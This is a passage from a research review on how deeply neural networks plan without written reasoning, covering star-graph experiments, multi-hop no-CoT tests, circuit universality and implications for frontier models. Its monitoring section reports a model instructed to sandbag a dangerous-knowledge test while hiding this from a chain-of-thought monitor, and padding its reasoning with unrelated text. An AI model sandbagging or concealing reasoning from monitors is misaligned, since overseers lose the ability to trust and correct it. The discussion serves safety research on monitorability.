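| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch on 100,000 stars | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 stars | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 stars | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 stars | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 stars | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on 100 stars | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt, reasoning switched off | 7 |

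The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which raised its accuracy to the level of guessing. On three-step stars, its accuracy then jumped to nearly 100%. On four-step stars, it never made that jump and memorized its training examples instead.

The eight-layer transformer that Xu and colleagues trained should have had enough layers for a fourth step, since a six-layer transformer trained by Brinkmann and colleagues followed five edges up a tree. Xu and colleagues also tried 16 and 32 layers, more attention heads and wider layers, but none of these changes helped with four steps.

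Larger models handled extra arms much better than longer arms. With ten arms, the small transformer did not even learn to name the centre's neighbours. Qwen2.5-7B solved ten-armed stars perfectly at three steps, but at four steps it could only guess, regardless of the number of arms. Graph size does not explain the failures, since GPT-4o solved a 31-node star with ten arms of three nodes but failed on a 13-node star with two arms of six.

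GPT-5.4's ability declines gradually as the number of steps increases. With examples in the prompt, its average skill was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six. It was above chance at seven, but not at eight. Without examples, it passed at five steps, one more than GPT-4o under the same conditions.

### Discovering a strategy and executing it

The researchers then tested each fine-tuned model on stars with longer arms than the hardest shape it had mastered. Qwen3-32B, trained only on five-step stars, still beat chance at eight steps. The abstract gives eight as the limit for GPT-4o too, but the main text reports that it reached four steps beyond its training, which would make nine. When the researchers trained these models directly on six-step stars, neither did better than guessing.

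So the models could execute a six-step strategy but could not discover it from six-step problems alone. This distinction between discovering a strategy and executing it is the most useful idea in *The Depth Ceiling*, and two further experiments support it.

In the first, the researchers trained the models to write out the path from the target back to the first node on the arm. Every language model learned this within about 20 training updates, even on stars that required 20 steps, where average skill was at least 0.99. The small transformer also solved 20-step stars, except those with ten arms. The task is easy for a model that has been shown the method and can write out the steps.

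In the second, they taught the small transformer to write the path, then removed the nodes from its training answers one at a time until only the final answer was left. On stars with two arms, the transformer could then do six steps in its activations, twice as many as it had learned to do on its own. Even then, it failed at seven steps, and with more than two arms it managed at most three.

The distinction also reconciles the failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan found on star graphs with the success of Saparov and colleagues, whose small transformers looked 15 or more steps ahead almost perfectly. Xu and colleagues, like Frydenlund, attribute the difference to easier problems in the training data. Saparov and colleagues included shallow graphs, and a transformer that has learned to do two rounds of a computation needs only a small change to do three.

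Beyond their training depth, the fine-tuned models often named a node on the correct arm that was too far from the centre. Such errors made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes. If the correct arm runs 7, 5, 1, 8 from the centre, for example, the model might answer 1 instead of 5. One would expect this error from a model that works back from the target and stops too soon. In the small transformer, attention concentrated on the correct arm when training had succeeded with three or more arms, and spread evenly over the graph when training had failed. But the researchers did not intervene on the attention, so the evidence for working backwards is weaker than in the tree-climbing transformer.

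### How firm is the ceiling?

The small transformer trained on 100,000 stars, 500 times each, while GPT-4o trained on 100 stars, ten times each. This difference makes GPT-4o's success at five steps look more impressive and its failure at six less conclusive. Xu and colleagues say that the cost of fine-tuning closed models limited their data, and that they cannot rule out a higher ceiling with more. They doubt that more data would help, because performance drops from near perfect to chance when one step is added.

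An abrupt drop would also appear if a model either learns the method in a given training run or doesn't. The detailed scores suggest that luck plays a part. On five-step stars, GPT-4o succeeded with two, three, five and ten arms but failed with four, and there is no obvious reason why four should be hardest. Qwen3-32B succeeded only with four and five arms. Repeated runs might well produce some successes at six steps.

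The researchers measured GPT-5.4's seven steps using examples in the prompt, because OpenAI doesn't let outsiders fine-tune the model. The same method gave four steps for GPT-4o, compared with five after fine-tuning, so they treat seven as a lower bound. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-5.4 was trained on. Its training may have included path-finding puzzles of many depths, in which case its score measures execution more than discovery. The natural comparison would then be with the eight steps that GPT-4o could execute after fine-tuning, and the newer model would show no gain.

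No developer trains a frontier model on problems of a single depth. Ordinary text and reinforcement learning tasks mix easy and hard problems, and according to the paper, that mixture allows deep strategies to develop. Training on a single depth is a good way to isolate the discovery of strategies, but it probably makes the ceiling on latent planning look lower than it would be in practice. The researchers acknowledge that real tasks such as writing code may offer partial cues that a star graph lacks. On the other hand, models trained by reinforcement learning can usually write out their reasoning, so they have less need to learn to plan without writing it out.

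### Chaining facts without writing anything

Another way to measure hidden steps is to ask a question that requires several facts in sequence and make the model answer immediately. "What element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death?" takes two hops, from Tesla to 86 and from 86 to radon. Such questions test how many dependent steps a model can complete before it writes anything, which also limits it on a star graph. They don't test planning as such, because the model doesn't have to choose between routes.

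In an early study, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that the models could not have memorized the combined answers. Without a chain of thought, the models failed completely to combine two invented facts learned from separate documents. They succeeded when both facts appeared in the same document or prompt, or when one of them was a real fact from pretraining.

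Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions that used only real facts and were built so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Because Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be switched off, Greenblatt wrote the start of its answer and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong. He thinks there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

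The two better models got their scores with the help of filler, a string of numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 18% on three-hop questions. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but the model runs its layers at each one, so it can do more computation in parallel. They don't lengthen the sequence of layers between the question and the answer.

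Part of the difficulty is recalling the facts. When Greenblatt put a table of possible answers for each hop in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 was perfect at two and three hops and over 75% accurate at four. A star graph task is similar to this version of the test because the prompt contains all the graph's edges.

GPT-6 Astra goes further. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), wrote 24 prompts and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. One group of questions starts from a city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model must count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani lengthened the chain by describing the city less and less directly:

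| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube given as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm given as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol's at two or three. The study is informal. Each percentage comes from only 20 or 50 attempts, and Astra might skip a hop in some of the questions. But Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training. OpenAI's interface also reported no reasoning tokens on any attempt.

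*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports the result most directly relevant to the seven-step ceiling. On a lookup task with up to ten hops, Astra made no mistakes, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. Solving a star backwards is also a chain of lookups, so Astra could probably execute more than seven steps on one. But the lookup task gives the model its starting point, whereas on a star the model has to work out that it should begin at the target. The result is therefore strong evidence about execution, but little evidence about whether Astra could discover the backward strategy.

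### Minutes of hidden work

A model's time horizon, a cruder measure that covers more kinds of task, is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, applied it to maths problems that the model must answer immediately, using another model's estimates of how long people would take. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute measured horizons of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol on competition maths. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

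*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour over a wider set of tasks. Earlier in 2026, the same group had expected horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The new estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would score zero on ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks. The group added these because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the real benchmarks, so the existing tasks were too easy to show where it fails. Adding them cut the estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. A commenter objected that Astra might do quite well on some tasks that long.

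For planning, the results on individual puzzles matter more than the average. Astra solved 78% of the chess puzzles, compared with 34% for GPT-5.5, and 70% of the Tower of London problems, which involve rearranging balls on pegs in as few moves as possible, compared with 37%. Yet its horizon was only about 17 seconds on Tower of London and a little over a minute on chess, and it solved only 31% of the sudokus. The horizons may be short because these tasks require the model to consider alternatives, which a chain of lookups doesn't. They may also be short simply because people do these tasks quickly, since the horizon is measured against human speed.

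### Why did Astra improve so much?

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once before producing a token. The Sokoban agent's three ticks per move work on the same principle. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model design, points out that looping adds hidden computation much as extra layers would, and does not by itself suppress written reasoning.

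Subramani suspects that looping helps by letting a model run its early layers again. An ordinary transformer runs each layer only once per token, so if it works out the first fact in a late layer and the second is stored in an early layer, it is too late to look up the second. This explanation is plausible, but Balesni and colleagues had tried to make models store invented facts in the right order across layers, and the models still could not combine them.

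According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak instead attributes the fall in Astra's monitorability to greater intelligence, not to changes in architecture. Subramani replies that this doesn't explain how the model could fit in more steps.

The number of layers a computation can pass through unseen may not have grown much. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring this by the longest run of computation between points that people can read. Subramani understands Astra's figure to be within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and GPT-4 could barely manage two hops of reasoning. If that is right, most of the improvement came from better use of the available depth. This would fit the distinction between discovery and execution, since earlier models would have had room for more steps than they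 had learned to take.

### What follows for monitoring

The case for monitoring a model's chain of thought rests partly on the design of the transformer. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak argues that a long enough computation has to pass through text, because results can return to the lower layers only through written tokens. Xu and colleagues take their ceiling as evidence that current models do have to write out long computations, and so as a safety margin for monitoring.

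The margin applies only to plans that need many steps. Sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, may need hardly any. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that reads only the chain of thought. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra can also fill its chain of thought with unrelated text. When told not to think about a history question, it described a sunlit desk and a mug and still gave the right answer.

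Longer reasoning was much harder to hide. In another test, OpenAI had Astra work on software while secretly solving maths problems hard enough to take between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output. A monitor that could see both the reasoning and the actions detected every attempt. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which is consistent with the depth ceiling. In both tests, however, OpenAI had instructed the model to be secretive, so the results measure its ability to hide reasoning rather than its tendency to do so.

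A model with limited planning depth in each forward pass could still carry out a long plan. An agent runs its layers thousands of times during a task and reads the results of its actions. It could take one harmless-looking step, look at the new situation and work out the next, without ever holding the whole plan in its activations. Improvising like this needs little depth at any one moment, but a plan that depends on exact preparation many steps in advance would be harder to carry out unseen.

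The ceiling on latent planning can also change. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, partly because its models have become much smarter without written reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues had warned in *Monitoring Monitorability*, also from OpenAI, that new training methods and continued scaling might weaken this kind of monitoring. OpenAI says it will not accept a decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit, but Gizmodo notes that the company has not said how it would define that limit.

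Training could also move a strategy out of the text. The small transformer that first wrote its path and then learned to leave out the nodes ended up with a deeper latent strategy than it could discover alone. A developer who rewards a frontier model for shorter reasoning might unintentionally produce a similar effect. The model would discover the strategy in writing, where discovery is easy, and then learn to execute it where no monitor can read it. Nobody has shown this in a frontier model, but the possibility means that a limit on discovering latent strategies offers less protection than a limit on executing them would. Astra appears to have raised the limit on execution.

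## Do mechanisms found in small networks recur in large ones?

Some simple parts of small networks recur in large ones. For example, attention heads that look back one token form at about the same point in training in language models of different sizes. Whole algorithms recur less reliably, and even small transformers trained on similar graph problems have learned different ones. An algorithm found in a small planner suggests what to look for in a language model, but researchers still have to check whether it is there.

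### Two versions of the hypothesis

Universality is the idea that different networks converge on the same mechanisms. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated it as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. They had seen detectors for curves and one other simple feature in four image-recognition networks of different designs. They called this evidence anecdotal and did not know whether features generally recur across networks or whether these simple ones are exceptions.

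If the hypothesis were true in its strongest form, researchers could catalogue features in something like a periodic table and recognize them in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one by one and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed that some lessons might transfer and others might not.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality means that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Weak universality means that they share underlying principles, but each model implements these in its own, somewhat arbitrary way. Under the strong version, we would expect any similar network that plans routes to have something like the Sokoban network's kernels, whereas under the weak version we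 would expect it to share only the general method, such as extending chains of moves from both ends, possibly with different parts.

### Shuffling cards and adding hours

Chughtai and colleagues tested both versions on networks small enough to reverse-engineer. One of their tasks amounts to combining shuffles of five cards. The network receives two of the 120 possible shuffles, *a* and *b*, and has to name the single shuffle *c* that has the same effect as doing both. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine like this a group.

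In their account, the network assigns each shuffle a matrix, *ρ*(*a*), chosen so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. It multiplies the matrices for *a* and *b*, then scores every possible answer by

tr(*ρ*(*a*) *ρ*(*b*) *ρ*(*c*)<sup>−1</sup>),

where tr is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The score is highest for the right answer, because the matrices then cancel out. Each group has several such systems of matrices, called representations. The simplest one for shuffles is a single number, +1 or −1, which records whether a shuffle takes an even or an odd number of swaps.

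Chughtai and colleagues trained two network designs on seven mathematical groups, from four random starting points each, and concluded that all the networks used the same algorithm. But among 50 networks trained on five-card shuffles with identical data and design, the representations they learned, and the order in which they learned them, varied from run to run. Most relied on two representations and some on more. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

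Even the shared algorithm is disputed. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of +1 and −1. The neurons in their networks sorted shuffles into classes, such as all those that put a particular card in a particular place, and the networks worked out the answer from the classes it belonged to. They found that most of the earlier evidence fitted this account equally well.

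Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure that both teams had missed and proposed an explanation that draws on both of theirs. They used it to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of their networks, while the two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee of accuracy. These networks had a single hidden layer and performed a task that mathematicians understand completely. Claims that two much larger networks share an algorithm deserve at least as much caution as claims about these small ones.

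The answer also depends on how abstractly one describes the algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers on a dial of 59, in the way that 10 o'clock plus three hours makes 1 o'clock. Some networks place the numbers on a circle and add their angles, which the researchers call the Clock algorithm. Others take the midpoint between the two numbers and work out which slice of the circle it falls in, which they call the Pizza algorithm. The scores for a possible answer *c* are

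Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where *w* sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both scores normally peak at the right answer, but the extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks to zero when *a* and *b* are on opposite sides. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, so a single Pizza cannot tell the two sums apart. Networks get round this by using several circles with different spacings. Small changes in a network's width or in the strength of its attention were enough to switch it from one algorithm to the other.

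McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of the same procedure. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network picks the number that appears in every set. Similarly, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks of both types with one to four layers.

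So weak universality holds for this task if the description is abstract enough. But that description leaves out the Pizza algorithm's trouble with opposite numbers, and people who study a small network to learn about a large one often want to predict that kind of failure.

### Transfer between language models

In language models, at least one mechanism found in a small network largely recurs in a larger one. Given a text saying that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to somebody, GPT-2 Small can predict "Matthew" as the recipient. In the circuit that earlier researchers identified, some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and "mover" heads copy the remaining name. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found all of these parts in the larger GPT-2 Medium. One type of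 head behaved somewhat differently. In the small model, such heads attend to all the names, while the one in the larger model attends only to the repeated name and lowers its score.

They then examined a second task in GPT-2 Medium, naming the colour of one of three objects mentioned in the prompt. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 mattered for both. The model got only 49.6% of the colours right. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit work more like the name circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%. They had used their understanding of one circuit to repair the other, which is strong evidence that the two share a mechanism.

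The 78% overlap is between two tasks within one model, so it doesn't measure transfer from a small model to a large one. The evidence for transfer is that the name circuit reappears in a second GPT-2 model, which is closely related to the first. The overlap may also depend on using whole heads as the unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, in models of up to 4 billion parameters, circuits that are more consistent across examples of one task tend to be less distinct from the circuits for other tasks. In the model where it compared all three kinds of unit, circuits made of whole heads and blocks were far more consistent than circuits made of neurons or sparse features.

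Studies from 2026 suggest that the information models represent transfers better than the circuits that process it. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied 110 pairs of language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used unlabelled prompts to fit a linear map between the activations of each pair, then used the map to transfer tools such as a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. How well the tools worked in the second model depended on what the prompts covered. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found a similar correspondence in much smaller models, where the features from two training runs pointed in different directions but matched after a rotation.

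The evidence that circuits recur across models is weaker. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models trained on code and found that both had circuits for the same concepts, but at different depths and built up differently over the layers. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found different circuits in three models of about a billion parameters. It warns that if circuits also differ between models with 70 billion parameters or more, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports 52% to 82% structural similarity between modular-arithmetic circuits in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, and cautions that this is too low to call the circuits universal. None of these results concerns planning.

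### Five ways for a claim to generalize

Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what makes two circuits the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which a claim about one model could hold in another:

- functional: components in both models do the same job
- positional: they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth
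- developmental: they form at a similar point in training
- relational: they interact with other components in the same way
- configurational: they correspond to similar geometric structures in the weights or activations.

Trott treats the functional match as the minimum and the others as further grounds for confidence.

To try out the scheme, Trott looked at 1-back heads, which attend from each token to the one before it. In a sentence of *n* tokens, a head's score is

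*R* = (1 / (*n* − 1)) · Σ<sub>i=2</sub><sup>n</sup> *A*(*i*, *i* − 1),

where *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of its attention that token *i* gives to the previous token. Trott measured this at 16 points during the training of Pythia models, a family of open language models, in four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine training runs with different random seeds.

In all four sizes, 1-back attention emerged at about the same point, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. In larger models, the heads formed slightly earlier and became stronger. Their position was less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott recorded where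 the heads attend but did not test whether the models' predictions depend on them, so we don't know whether the heads do the same job in models of different sizes.

These heads are relevant to planning because the tree-climbing transformer uses something very similar in its first layer to join the two ends of each edge. Brinkmann and colleagues note this similarity and also compare their deduction heads to induction heads, which are common in language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it, whereas a deduction head copies what came before. Language models therefore have components similar to both main parts of the transformer's mechanism, but this doesn't show that they ever combine them to find paths.

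Trott's scheme can be applied to the claim that a network finds a route by stepping back from the goal, one edge per layer:

| Type of match | What should hold in another network | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Its heads step back from the goal, and its answer depends on them | Interventions confirm it in the tree-climbing transformer. Attention patterns suggest it in a small star-graph transformer, and errors hint at it in language models. |
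| Positional | Each step back happens at a corresponding layer | Researchers matched steps to layers in the tree-climbing transformer, but not in language models. |
| Developmental | The heads form at a similar stage of training | The star-graph study tracked accuracy during training, but not the formation of heads. |
| Relational | The heads rely on an earlier layer that joins the two ends of each edge | The tree-climbing transformer works this way, and the maze transformers also begin by joining the ends of each connection. |
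| Configurational | The relevant weights or activations have a matching geometry | These studies made no such comparison. |

The hint from language models is weak because two different mechanisms could explain the errors that fine-tuned models made on longer stars in *The Depth Ceiling*. The models may have stepped backward from the target and stopped too soon. Or they may have used path merging to work out which nodes lead to the target within a certain distance, and that distance did not reach the first node.

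### Different algorithms for similar graphs

The strongest evidence for universality among the small planners comes from the Sokoban network, which developed the same kinds of path channels and kernels in repeated training runs. This is closer to strong universality than anything Chughtai and colleagues found. However, the runs all used the same network design, puzzles and training method, and differed only in their random starting points.

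Transformers that find paths in graphs vary much more. The one studied by Brinkmann and colleagues works backward from the goal, while those studied by Saparov and colleagues merge sets of reachable nodes across the whole graph at once. The star-graph transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* probably traces the arm back from its target. Cohen and colleagues found something like a set of coordinates, with some heads attending to edges at the current node and others to edges at the target. A one-layer transformer in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (2024) seems to have learned codes for the nodes that let it estimate distances to the goal. A simplified version of this procedure produced almost exactly the same paths as the trained model on 2,000 new pairs of nodes.

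The networks also had different tasks and designs, so this doesn't refute universality on its own. Brinkmann and colleagues used trees and let each token attend only to earlier ones. Saparov and colleagues used graphs with many routes and let every token attend to every other, which makes it easier to build up a set of reachable nodes for each node. The two algorithms are also more alike than their names suggest, since the tree-climbing transformer merges pieces of path when the goal is far away. A fair test would train several copies of each design on the same graphs and analyse them all with the same method.

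Small differences in the task seem to be enough to change the algorithm. In *The Depth Ceiling*, the small transformer that solved two-armed stars spread its attention about evenly, unlike those that solved stars with more arms. The researchers suggest that it followed one arm forwards and, if that arm did not lead to the target, chose the other by elimination.

One could still describe both climbing and merging as ways of joining edges until the start and the goal connect, much as McCracken and colleagues group Clock and Pizza under one description. That would preserve weak universality but hide a large difference in reach. With six layers, climbing covers five edges, while merging could cover 32. To work out how far a language model can plan in one forward pass, we need to know which of the two it uses.

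Language models differ from these small networks in size, design, training data and the form of the problem. Brinkmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models trained on ordinary text solve such problems in a similar way. The small networks still make the question testable. Qwen3-32B, whose weights are public, learned to solve five-step stars. Researchers could take two stars whose correct arms share a node partway along and swap the activations that should represent that node. If the model traces the path back from the target, this swap should not change its answer, but inserting the activations for a node from another arm should redirect it.

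## Which inferences from a small planner to a frontier model hold up?

Small planners show that training can produce planning in a network that nobody programmed to plan. They are only slight evidence that a particular frontier model plans, and even weaker evidence about how it would do so. Their failures can be informative only when researchers know what caused them.

### Training can produce planning

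Before researchers examined the internals of these networks, they had good reason to expect no planning there. Jenner and colleagues cite earlier findings that transformers and similar networks tend to add up the results of many shallow circuits and improve their predictions a little with each layer. Such a network could play well using only a large collection of rules of thumb.

The Sokoban agent, the tree-climbing transformer and Leela are counterexamples to the claim that training can't produce planning, and one would be enough to refute it. Jenner and colleagues call their Leela result an existence proof for networks "in the wild", meaning networks not trained specifically to demonstrate such mechanisms. The Sokoban result is cleaner in one respect, because the agent learned only from rewards, while Leela learned to predict the output of a search.

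The Sokoban network's designers gave it a memory laid out like the board and several rounds of computation per move, so one could argue that its training was not entirely ordinary. The tree-climbing transformer has neither feature and still learned to plan by next-token prediction.

This inference is now less important for language models because there is direct evidence that they plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku can pick a rhyme before it starts the line, and Hanna and Ameisen found very short plans in Qwen models. The small networks are still the best evidence that training can produce something close to search.

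### Do frontier models therefore plan?

A network with 1.29 million parameters learned to plan from rewards alone. Frontier models are much larger, and developers now train them by reinforcement learning too, so they have probably also learned to plan. Bush and colleagues compare their agent, which drops a bad plan and forms a better one, with DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning that shows similar self-correction in its written reasoning.

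Jenner and colleagues are more cautious about their own network, writing that their results "certainly don't allow immediate conclusions about LLMs". They list as a limitation that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. This concern applies even more to Sokoban, where pushes can be irreversible. Other tasks make it easier to recover from mistakes. A model that writes a badly organized program can run the tests and rewrite the program if they fail, so it can often succeed without foreseeing the problem.

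The training signal also differs. The Sokoban agent gets 1 point for each box on a target and 10 more for finishing the level. If it traps a box on its fifth move, it can no longer earn the 10 points, and over many levels reinforcement learning makes such pushes less likely. Next-token training scores a language model on every token, and the model can predict most tokens well without knowing how the text will end. This training still favors some preparation, because later predictions draw on the activations at earlier tokens, and training can adjust those activations to improve the later predictions.

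Reinforcement learning makes language models more comparable to the Sokoban agent, but it also lets them earn the reward by writing their plans down. Xu and colleagues chose next-token training for *The Depth Ceiling* partly for this reason. The Sokoban agent can't write, so it has to keep its plan in its activations. Reinforcement learning produced an internal plan in the agent, but in a language model it might mostly improve the written reasoning.

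In the Sokoban network, 59 of the 96 channels represent paths. A language model also needs its weights for grammar, facts, code and much else, so some will be used for planning only if that improves predictions or rewards enough. But a large model has far more capacity, and the larger Qwen models do plan more than the smaller ones. Experiments on the small networks can't show how these two effects balance out.

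Because of these differences, we would expect to find planning in a Sokoban network whether or not frontier models plan. The differences don't rule out planning in frontier models. Taufeeque and colleagues call their own network a mesa-optimizer, but they say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

### How far should a small planner shift our beliefs?

Bayes' rule makes this point precise. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that frontier models search internally, in the sense of generating and comparing plans. Researchers then find a planner inside a network trained on one puzzle. Suppose the chance of finding it was 0.95 if frontier models search and 0.90 if they don't. All these numbers are invented. The new belief is

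(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.70) ≈ 0.31.

The estimated probability that the frontier model searches has risen by about one percentage point. A test on the frontier model itself could shift this estimate much more, for example if the test gave a positive result with probability 0.6 when the model searches and 0.1 when it doesn't.

| Evidence (all probabilities invented) | Probability if frontier models search | Probability if they don't | Belief afterwards, starting from 30% |
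|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers find a narrow planner | 0.95 | 0.90 | 31% |
| They look for one and find none | 0.05 | 0.10 | 18% |
| The test on the frontier model is positive | 0.60 | 0.10 | 72% |
| The test on the frontier model is negative | 0.40 | 0.90 | 16% |

With these numbers, about 33 narrow planners would shift the belief as far as one positive test does. Even that assumes each planner is independent evidence, which is unrealistic when several are Sokoban agents of the same design.

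The second row shows why the small studies were still worth doing. If researchers had closely examined the internals of a strong Sokoban agent and found no plan, they would have had good reason to doubt that larger networks search.

The 0.90 is the number most open to dispute, but it seems more reasonable than a lower figure. Sokoban is very hard to play well without planning, so a strong agent would probably need to plan whether or not frontier models do. Someone might argue instead that planning either comes naturally to neural networks in general or hardly ever arises, so narrow planners would be rare if frontier models don't search. Lowering the 0.90 to 0.50 on those grounds would raise the final belief to 45%.

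### Would they use the same mechanism?

Similar problems often have similar solutions. The Sokoban network extends chains backwards from the targets as well as forwards from the boxes, and the tree-climbing transformer works back from its goal. Language models fine-tuned on star graphs make errors that suggest they also work backwards. Working backwards makes many problems easier, so frontier models could plausibly do it too.

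But that description is too loose to predict much, and the details depend heavily on the network's design. The Sokoban network's kernels encode rules such as "extend this arrow one square to the right", which make sense only because its memory has a place for every square. Bush and colleagues looked for a plan square by square because each square's next state depends on its neighbours. Most tasks people give a language model have no such layout. For example, booking the hall and inviting the speakers are both steps in planning a conference, but they have no spatial relation that a kernel could learn.

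The Sokoban network also uses the same weights at every tick, so once it has learned to extend a chain by one square, it can repeat that step. An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so a transformer that climbs a tree has to learn the step again in every layer it uses. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which could reuse one learned step. Repeating a single planning step is therefore more plausible for Astra than for GPT-4o, but only examining Astra's internals could establish that it does this.

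A network's planning mechanism determines how its planning fails. The Sokoban network's plan fades with distance. The tree-climbing transformer's number of layers limits how many edges it can trace back, and the maze network that fills dead ends fails on mazes with loops. Even small transformers trained on similar graph problems have learned different algorithms, so anyone who assumes that a frontier model uses one of these mechanisms may look for the wrong failures.

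### Will large models fail where small ones did?

Saparov and colleagues made the boldest forecast of this kind in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. To estimate an upper limit on how well transformers can learn to search, they trained small ones on almost unlimited examples designed to be as helpful as possible. If transformers struggled with this data, they should struggle even more with the messier data used to train language models. Extra parameters did not help with larger graphs, so they inferred that "increasing model scale will not lead to robust search abilities".

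Saparov and colleagues also tested whether written steps would help. Besides depth-first search, they tried selection-inference, where at each step the transformer first selects a visited node that still has unvisited neighbours, then names one of those neighbours. This was again harder for four-layer transformers to learn as the graphs grew, and larger models did not learn it more easily on graphs of up to 45 nodes.

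*The Depth Ceiling* is one of the few papers to test small and large models on the same task, and its results support part of the forecast. Like the small transformer, the fine-tuned language models first learned to name a neighbour of the centre but, when the arms were too long, failed to learn which neighbour was right. However, none of the language models failed at the first stage, whereas the small transformer did on stars with ten arms.

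The paper attributes the small transformer's trouble with ten arms to a lack of capacity, and extra size removed it. The trouble with long arms came from training that gave no feedback until the model got every step right, and extra size helped only a little. This suggests that a small network's failure is a poor guide to large models when its size is the cause, but that a large model may also fail if it is trained in the same way that gave the small one nothing to learn from.

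Current models have done better with written reasoning than the forecast suggested. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the mazes in a set of pictures by writing out paths, and much weaker language models solved 20-step star-graph problems.

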